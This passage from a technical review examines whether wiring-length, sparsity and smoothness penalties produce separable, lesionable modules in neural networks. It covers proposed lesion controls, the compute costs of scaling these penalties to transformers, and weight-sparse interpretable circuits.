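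Tanner and colleagues describe such modules as nearly decomposable, a term that Herbert Simon used in 1962 for systems whose parts are partly but not fully independent. They argue that finding a group in a network doesn't show how independent it is, and that a researcher has to remove the group to find out. By that test, the face patch in Blauch and colleagues' vision model was only partly independent.

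Module boundaries may also move between tasks. When Tanner and colleagues trained one network on both tasks, they could tell which task it was doing from the way its neurons grouped. A neuron could belong to different modules during the two tasks. Someone who deletes a module found during one task to remove an ability may therefore also delete neurons that do something else in another.

### Specialisation does not follow from wiring, or require distance

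Even clearly separate structural modules may not specialise. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman gave two groups of 25 neurons one digit each. They found only weak specialisation even when modularity (Q) exceeded 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. Specialisation rose sharply only when very few connections linked the groups.

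A task with separable parts doesn't guarantee specialisation either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a memory task with two independent channels. Recurrent networks still developed neurons with mixed selectivity unless training also penalised the information shared between two groups of neurons chosen beforehand.

An L1 penalty can produce some specialisation even when neurons have no spatial positions. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Each network received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and computed a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) together, with separate outputs for each.

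Shi and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each result changed. For each calculation, they then kept the weights with the largest effects, at most about a quarter of each layer, and set the rest to zero. The remaining subnetwork performed its own calculation well and the others less well. With a strong L1 penalty, the subnetworks were much smaller and nearly as accurate as the full network, whereas with a penalty on squared weights they were larger and less accurate.

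The poor performance on other calculations is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shi and colleagues also removed output weights. A weight that leads only to the output for ab can't affect the output for a + b, so the subnetwork for a + b leaves it out, and the output for ab loses its input. This would happen even if the five calculations shared every hidden neuron.

The hidden layers provide better evidence. Shi and colleagues scored each weight by how strongly its importance was concentrated on one calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 under a strong L1 penalty. The first hidden layer remained much less specialised, so the calculations still shared their early steps.

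Shi and colleagues also combined the subnetworks to compute a(a + b), passing the addition subnetwork's result, along with a, to the multiplication subnetwork. Without retraining, this was at least as accurate as the full network's own calculation under the two strongest of the four penalties they show. This is good evidence that the subnetworks contain usable methods of adding and multiplying.

However, keeping a subnetwork alone shows only that its weights are sufficient for an ability. A researcher who wants to delete the ability also needs to know what else depends on those weights. Suppose weights 1 and 2 perform addition, and weights 2 and 3 perform multiplication. Either pair works when kept alone, but deleting the addition pair also breaks multiplication, because multiplication needs weight 2.

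Shi and colleagues' results also mean that a length-penalised network could be more specialised than one with no penalty because of sparsity alone.

### A lesion test with better controls

In some spatial networks, damaging one module mostly impairs one function. Examples are Soligo and colleagues' networks for moving through grids and Wołczyk and colleagues' network for digits and clothing, though the clothing experiment had no L1 control. In language models, most evidence about clusters comes from what the clusters respond to.

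A convincing test would train networks on several tasks, each with its own output. Some tasks should be independent and others should share a known step, such as remembering a stimulus. Removing the neurons for memory ought to harm every task that needs memory, so we shouldn't count this as a failure of modularity. The test would then need four controls:

| Control | Explanation it could rule out |
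|---|---|
| Lesions of equal size | Larger modules do more damage |
| An L1 network with equally many connections | Sparsity alone divides the work |
| Random compact patches | Any group of neighbours would have the same effect |
| Retraining after the lesion | The ability survives elsewhere in the network |

To make the lesions equal in size, researchers could remove the same number of neurons from each module, starting with those most typical of it. They should also check the total weight of the removed connections, because ten strongly connected neurons may matter more than thirty weakly connected ones. Part of this test could follow *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which lesions clusters and random groups of neurons, then compares the overall loss of accuracy and how much the loss differs between classes. As with Zhang and colleagues' scores, uneven losses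 may partly reflect a bias towards certain answers, so the test should also count false alarms.

The L1 network should match the length-penalised one in both accuracy and number of connections. Because the L1 penalty ignores neurons' positions, researchers would have to find that network's functional clusters from activity, and use the same method in both networks. If removing an L1 cluster were as selective as removing one from the length-penalised network, the length penalty would have affected only where the clusters were. That could still be useful, for example for finding a module on a diagram, but it wouldn't make the network easier to edit.

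To test whether a module's boundary separates different functions, researchers could lesion patches of the spatial network that have the module's size and shape but are centred at random places, including some that straddle two modules. If the boundary is real, lesioning the module should spare other abilities better than lesioning a patch that straddles the border. In a uniform ring or a smooth map, the border should make no difference.

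Retraining should come last, with the removed neurons kept silent. Researchers could train the damaged network on a few examples of the task it lost and compare its progress with that of a network that learned every task except that one. If the damaged network learns much faster, it probably still has much of what the task requires, and the lesion has only hidden the ability.

Researchers could also retrain another copy of the lesioned network on only its remaining abilities. Suppose a lesion destroys face recognition and cuts object recognition from 80% to 65%. If retraining on objects restores object recognition to 80% without restoring face recognition, the module wasn't independent, but researchers could still delete face recognition in practice. If the retraining also restores face recognition, the two abilities probably share too much for either to be removed this way.

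## Whether the penalties work in larger networks

Researchers have silenced modules almost only in small networks. A method that works on a few hundred neurons may fail on a language model with billions of weights. The table shows the largest published network for each kind of penalty.

| Penalty | Study | Largest network | Task | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with swapping | Liu and colleagues, *Growing Brains* | 400 recurrent neurons | 20 short cognitive tasks | None compared with L1 |
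| Length, without swapping | Blauch and colleagues | 6,144 neurons | Recognising faces, objects and scenes | Little |
| Length and communicability | Shakiba and colleagues | 312 recurrent neurons | Memory and choice | None compared with L1 on a grid, but both reached only 62% |
| Hard limit on length | Khona and colleagues | 2,500 recurrent neurons | 84 short cognitive tasks | None (80–82% accuracy, against 71% without the limit) |
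| Local wiring in attention | Binhuraib and colleagues | 16-layer BERT | Language understanding | 1.6 points on GLUE |
| Smoothed weights | *TopoNets* | 125 million parameters | Predicting text | Little on grammar, more on perplexity |
| Smoothed responses, trained from scratch | Rathi and colleagues | About 130 million parameters | Predicting text | Perplexity 11.5% higher |
| Smoothed responses, fine-tuned | *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* | 3 billion parameters | Questions about images, sound and text | None measurable |

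Smoothness losses have been used on much larger networks than length penalties, which were still being tested on small networks in 2025 and 2026. In those years, *Paying the price for reach* applied a distance-based penalty to up to 200 recurrent neurons, Shakiba and colleagues applied one to 312, and Soligo and colleagues used two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. No published study appears to have trained a language model with a penalty on connection length. Liu and colleagues raised the idea of fine-tuning one with brain-inspired modular training in 2023, but they describe their own tasks as toy problems, and each experiment took at most two hours on an M1 processor.

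The 3-billion-parameter model, Topo-Omni, is weaker evidence about scale than its size suggests, because the researchers only fine-tuned an existing model. They leave open whether similar regions would form in a model trained from scratch, or with much more data. The largest models trained with a smoothness loss from the start are more than 20 times smaller.

### What the penalties cost to compute

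One possible reason for the gap is the amount of computation required. The table compares a layer of 32 neurons, as in many of the small experiments, with a layer of 4,096. Each neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer, which has the same width.

| Quantity | 32 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between the two layers | 1,024 | 16.8 million |
| Swaps to try per round, with k = 30 | 930 | 123,000 |
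| Multiplications in one product of two square matrices | 33,000 | 69 billion |
| Pairs of neurons within the layer | 496 | 8.4 million |

A plain length penalty needs little memory even at the larger size. Storing 16.8 million distances as 32-bit numbers takes 67 megabytes, and a regular layout needs far less. If each layer is a 64 × 64 sheet, a connection's length depends only on how far it runs in each direction, so a list of 4,096 lengths covers every pair.

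Applying the penalty takes a few operations per weight in each training step. Ordinary training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and each TopoLM batch contains 49,152 tokens (48 texts of 1,024 tokens), so the penalty would add almost no computation. Soligo and colleagues' penalty slowed training by more than a tenth, but their networks were so small that any extra step was noticeable.

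Swapping scales less well. Liu and colleagues give its computational complexity as nkL, where n is the width of a layer, k the number of important neurons considered and L the number of layers. This counts the swaps, but evaluating each one also requires adding up the lengths of two neurons' connections. If the layers on either side have 4,096 neurons each, that means 16,384 weights per swap and about 2 billion per round, which is still manageable for a modern GPU.

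Thirty candidates for swapping make up almost all of a 32-neuron layer but less than 1% of a layer of 4,096. Considering the same share of the wider layer would take about 260 billion operations per round, and with the share held fixed, the work would grow with the cube of the layer's width. Swapping also increased memory use by almost half in Nainani's small networks.

The computation needed for communicability also grows with the cube of the width, because a matrix exponential takes roughly ten products of square matrices. For 4,096 neurons that is about 690 billion multiplications, and the program has to repeat them at every training step because the weights change. With batches the size of TopoLM's, this would add more than a quarter to the computation needed to train the layer, not counting the penalty's gradient. Routes through a deep network also cross layers, and treating 30 such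 layers as a single network would require 27,000 times as many multiplications for each matrix product, unless the calculation exploited the layered structure.

Smoothness losses on responses avoid similarly heavy computation by sampling neighbourhoods. Comparing every pair in the wide layer would take 8.4 million correlations, whereas TopoLM's five neighbourhoods contain at most 36,300 pairs, however large the sheet is. Topo-Omni samples 100 neighbourhoods per training step from a sheet that covers 100 transformer layers. However, two positions in one of TopoLM's neighbourhoods are never more than ten steps apart, so the loss does not directly affect how clusters at opposite ends of a large sheet relate to each other.

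Topo-Omni also requires computation that sampling doesn't reduce. The projection onto the sheet needs an inverse, which the program has to recalculate as the projection changes, and the computation again grows with the cube of the width. The loss in *TopoNets* blurs a map, which requires no pairs or inverses and takes computation proportional to the number of weights.

The amount of computation required can therefore explain why nobody has tried communicability or thorough swapping on wide layers, but not why the plain length penalty has been tried only on small networks.

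### Networks of 50, 100 and 200 neurons

In *Paying the price for reach*, Aslan and Nitschke tested how a spatial penalty interacts with network size. Their penalty used the product of distance and communicability. They trained 20 recurrent networks for each combination of size (50, 100 or 200 neurons) and λ (from 0.01 to 0.25).

The task imitates foraging. The network receives a signal for one of four seasons for 20 time steps, then only noise for 10, then a food colour for 20, and must output whether to eat the food. Yellow food is always safe, and each season has one other safe colour: red in autumn, blue in winter, green in spring and purple in summer.

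Networks of every size reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy under a weak or moderate penalty. As λ increased, total weight fell steeply at first and connections became shorter, though a few long ones remained even at λ = 0.25. Aslan and Nitschke recommend a λ between 0.05 and 0.10, which produced sparse, short wiring while keeping average accuracy at 95% or more.

The largest networks appeared the most sensitive to strong penalties. Their average accuracy fell to 88.3% at λ = 0.16, while the 50-neuron networks stayed above 90%. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between network sizes at any λ. Aslan and Nitschke conclude that the best λ falls as networks grow, but accuracy peaked at a higher λ for 100 neurons (0.05) than for 50 (0.03) or 200 (0.01).

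Accuracies around 90% are also only slightly higher than a network can reach without remembering the season. A network that eats only yellow food, whatever the season, is right for 20 of the 24 combinations of season and colour, or 83.3% if all are equally common. The average would be 88.3% if 6 of the 20 networks solved the task and the other 14 ignored the season. The strong penalties may therefore have removed much of the memory that the task was meant to test.

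The recommended range is unlikely to carry over to wide layers, because multiplying by communicability weakens the penalty more in larger networks. If all connections are equal, the communicability of a pair is about 0.034 in a network of 50 neurons, 0.009 in one of 200 and 0.0004 in one of 4,096. The longer distances in larger grids only partly offset this decrease.

The effect of λ on modularity (Q) also depended on network size. Q rose with λ in the two larger sizes, to between about 0.15 and 0.18, but in the smallest networks it started near 0.26, fell and then rose again. Aslan and Nitschke describe the modules as functional clusters, but they identified them from the weights alone. Their largest networks have only 40,000 recurrent weights, whereas two layers of 4,096 units have about 400 times as many connections between them.

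### Distance along the residual stream

Transformers present a more basic problem, because all their layers read from and add to the same residual stream. Liu and colleagues gave each entry of the stream one position for all layers, so the penalty covers connections into and out of the stream but not the distance between blocks. Suppose a neuron in block 1 writes to the entry directly above it, and a neuron in block 30 reads that entry from directly above. With the layer spacing of 0.5 that they used for their transformer, the two connections have a total length of 1, the same as if the blocks were adjacent.

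Such a penalty would probably produce modules that run as columns through the whole depth of the model. These columns could suit a model that handles different subjects separately, but they wouldn't separate early steps of a calculation from late ones. Ordering the residual stream's dimensions to shorten connections in one block may lengthen them in another.

Researchers could instead make the penalty grow with the number of blocks between two neurons, but no single weight joins neurons in different blocks. The strength of their link is calculated by multiplying the first neuron's write weight by the second's read weight at each entry of the stream, then adding the products. If the first writes to two entries with weights (1, 1) and the second reads them with weights (1, −1), the link is zero, although a wiring cost would count all four weights. Penalising the links themselves would mean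 calculating about 7.3 billion of them in a model with 30 blocks of 4,096 neurons.

Smoothness losses avoid this problem because they need only distances between positions on a sheet, not lengths for connections. This probably does more than compute requirements to explain why they were used in transformers first. It also means their success there doesn't show that a length penalty would work.

### Features that share neurons

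A neuron has one position, but it may help represent many features, such as an open bracket or the name of a city. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) discusses a suspected reason called superposition, the hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger sparse network by packing its features into shared neurons.

Suppose a layer of 4,096 neurons represents 10,000 features and spreads each feature over 50 neurons. The average neuron then helps represent about 122 features, and no position can put it close to all the other neurons that represent those features.

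A length penalty might push each feature into a small neighbourhood of neurons. This would make features easier to find but leave fewer ways to combine neurons. When the layer is arranged as a 64 × 64 sheet, only about 16,000 of its 8.4 million pairs of neurons are immediate neighbours, even counting diagonals. If large models depend on superposition for their performance, locality could harm them more than it harms a small network that needs only a few features.

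### Too few dimensions, or too many

The number of dimensions limits how many neurons can be close to any one neuron. The next table shows three arrangements of 4,096 neurons, each with nearest neighbours one unit apart.

| Layout | Average distance | Largest distance | Neurons within 2 units of a central neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 sheet | 33 | 89 | 12 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 cube | 11 | 26 | 32 |
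| 12 dimensions, two positions along each | 2.4 | 3.5 | 793 |

A neuron that needs 100 partners can't have them all nearby on the sheet, but it easily can in 12 dimensions. But adding dimensions also weakens the reason for using distance. On the sheet, the longest connection adds 89 times as much to the penalty as the shortest one of equal weight. In 12 dimensions the ratio is only 3.5, so the penalty behaves much more like an ordinary L1 penalty.

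Researchers can tune the number of dimensions of the space in which neurons are placed. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) introduces LeWi, which learns a position for each neuron in a space of chosen dimension. Neurons in adjacent layers connect only if they are within a fixed radius, and the distance between them also affects the connection's strength. The radius is close to the typical starting distance, so only some pairs start connected. Training then moves neurons into or out of range according to the prediction loss. LeWi uses the positions to select useful connections, not to save wiring.

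Another reply is that a neuron's useful partners don't all have to be close, provided that the network's connections form a hierarchy. On the 64 × 64 sheet, a neuron with 20 partners scattered at random has connections with a total length of about 670. The total falls to about 150 if the sheet is divided into modules of 8 × 8 neurons and the neuron has 16 partners in its own module, three in a surrounding region of 32 × 32 and one anywhere on the sheet. A few long connections still link every part of the sheet.

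Brains have mostly short connections and few long ones, which shows that such a compromise can support complex abilities in three dimensions. In artificial networks, whether it works depends on the task. It works only if most of a neuron's useful input can come from a small group of neurons, and a length penalty requires the same condition to produce modules. Nobody has yet shown that text prediction can be divided in this way.

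### Readable circuits without geometry

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to make networks that people could understand by limiting the number of connections, regardless of length. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, in most models over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

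Most of their transformers had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, and learned to predict Python code. Liu and colleagues had removed layer normalisation, but these researchers replaced it with a version that only rescales activity, so an entry of zero stays zero. This deals with one obstacle that a length penalty would also face in a transformer.

They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else held at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on its task dropped severely.

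The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. A second circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and long lists did make the model close nested lists wrongly.

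A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each have a meaning that can be stated, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. These results did not require assigning neurons positions in space.

But these circuits aren't necessarily modules. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve different behaviours. Gao and colleagues' lesions show that the circuit is necessary for closing strings, but not that deleting it would leave everything else unharmed. They found that concepts in more complex circuits were still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

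Keeping the circuits readable is also difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making the models sparser made them worse at predicting code, but widening them with the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both prediction and readability. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

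### What short connections would have to add

Much of that inefficiency comes from the hardware. GPUs multiply matrices in large tiles, so when the nonzero weights are scattered, the GPU processes tiles that are mostly zeros. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its tile-based units but about 60 trillion in its other units. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring that can carry any weight to any circuit.

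Local connections could help because they put the nonzero weights close together in the matrix. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons in a row, and each connects to the neuron directly above it in the next layer and to the 64 on either side of that one. About 3% of the weights are nonzero. If the GPU processes the matrix in tiles of 128 × 128 weights, only 94 of the 1,024 tiles contain nonzero weights. Scattering the same number of nonzero weights at random would put some in every tile.

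A soft length penalty might not achieve this benefit. Adding 1,000 stray long connections to the half million short ones could put connections in about two thirds of the tiles that would otherwise be empty. A hard limit on length, like the one Khona and colleagues used, would keep those tiles empty.

On a GPU, a neuron's assigned position doesn't determine where its weights are stored, so shortening a connection saves no energy by itself. Shorter connections could save energy on neuromorphic chips, which are modeled on nervous systems and can give artificial neurons physical locations. Aslan and Nitschke suggest that their results could guide the design of such systems, but they trained their networks in ordinary software and report no energy measurements.

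To help with interpretability, a length penalty would have to separate abilities better than sparsity alone. Gao and colleagues' method, which keeps the weights with the largest absolute values, could easily be adapted to test this. It would keep the weights with the largest |w|/d instead, where d is the connection's length. A weight of 0.5 over five units would score 0.1 and rank below a weight of 0.3 over one unit. Both versions of the model would have the same number of connections.

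Researchers could then compare how well the two models predict code, how large their circuits are, and whether deleting the circuit for one task leaves unrelated tasks intact. If the spatial model's circuits were no easier to remove without harming other tasks, its worse predictions, if any, would be worth accepting only for faster or more efficient hardware.
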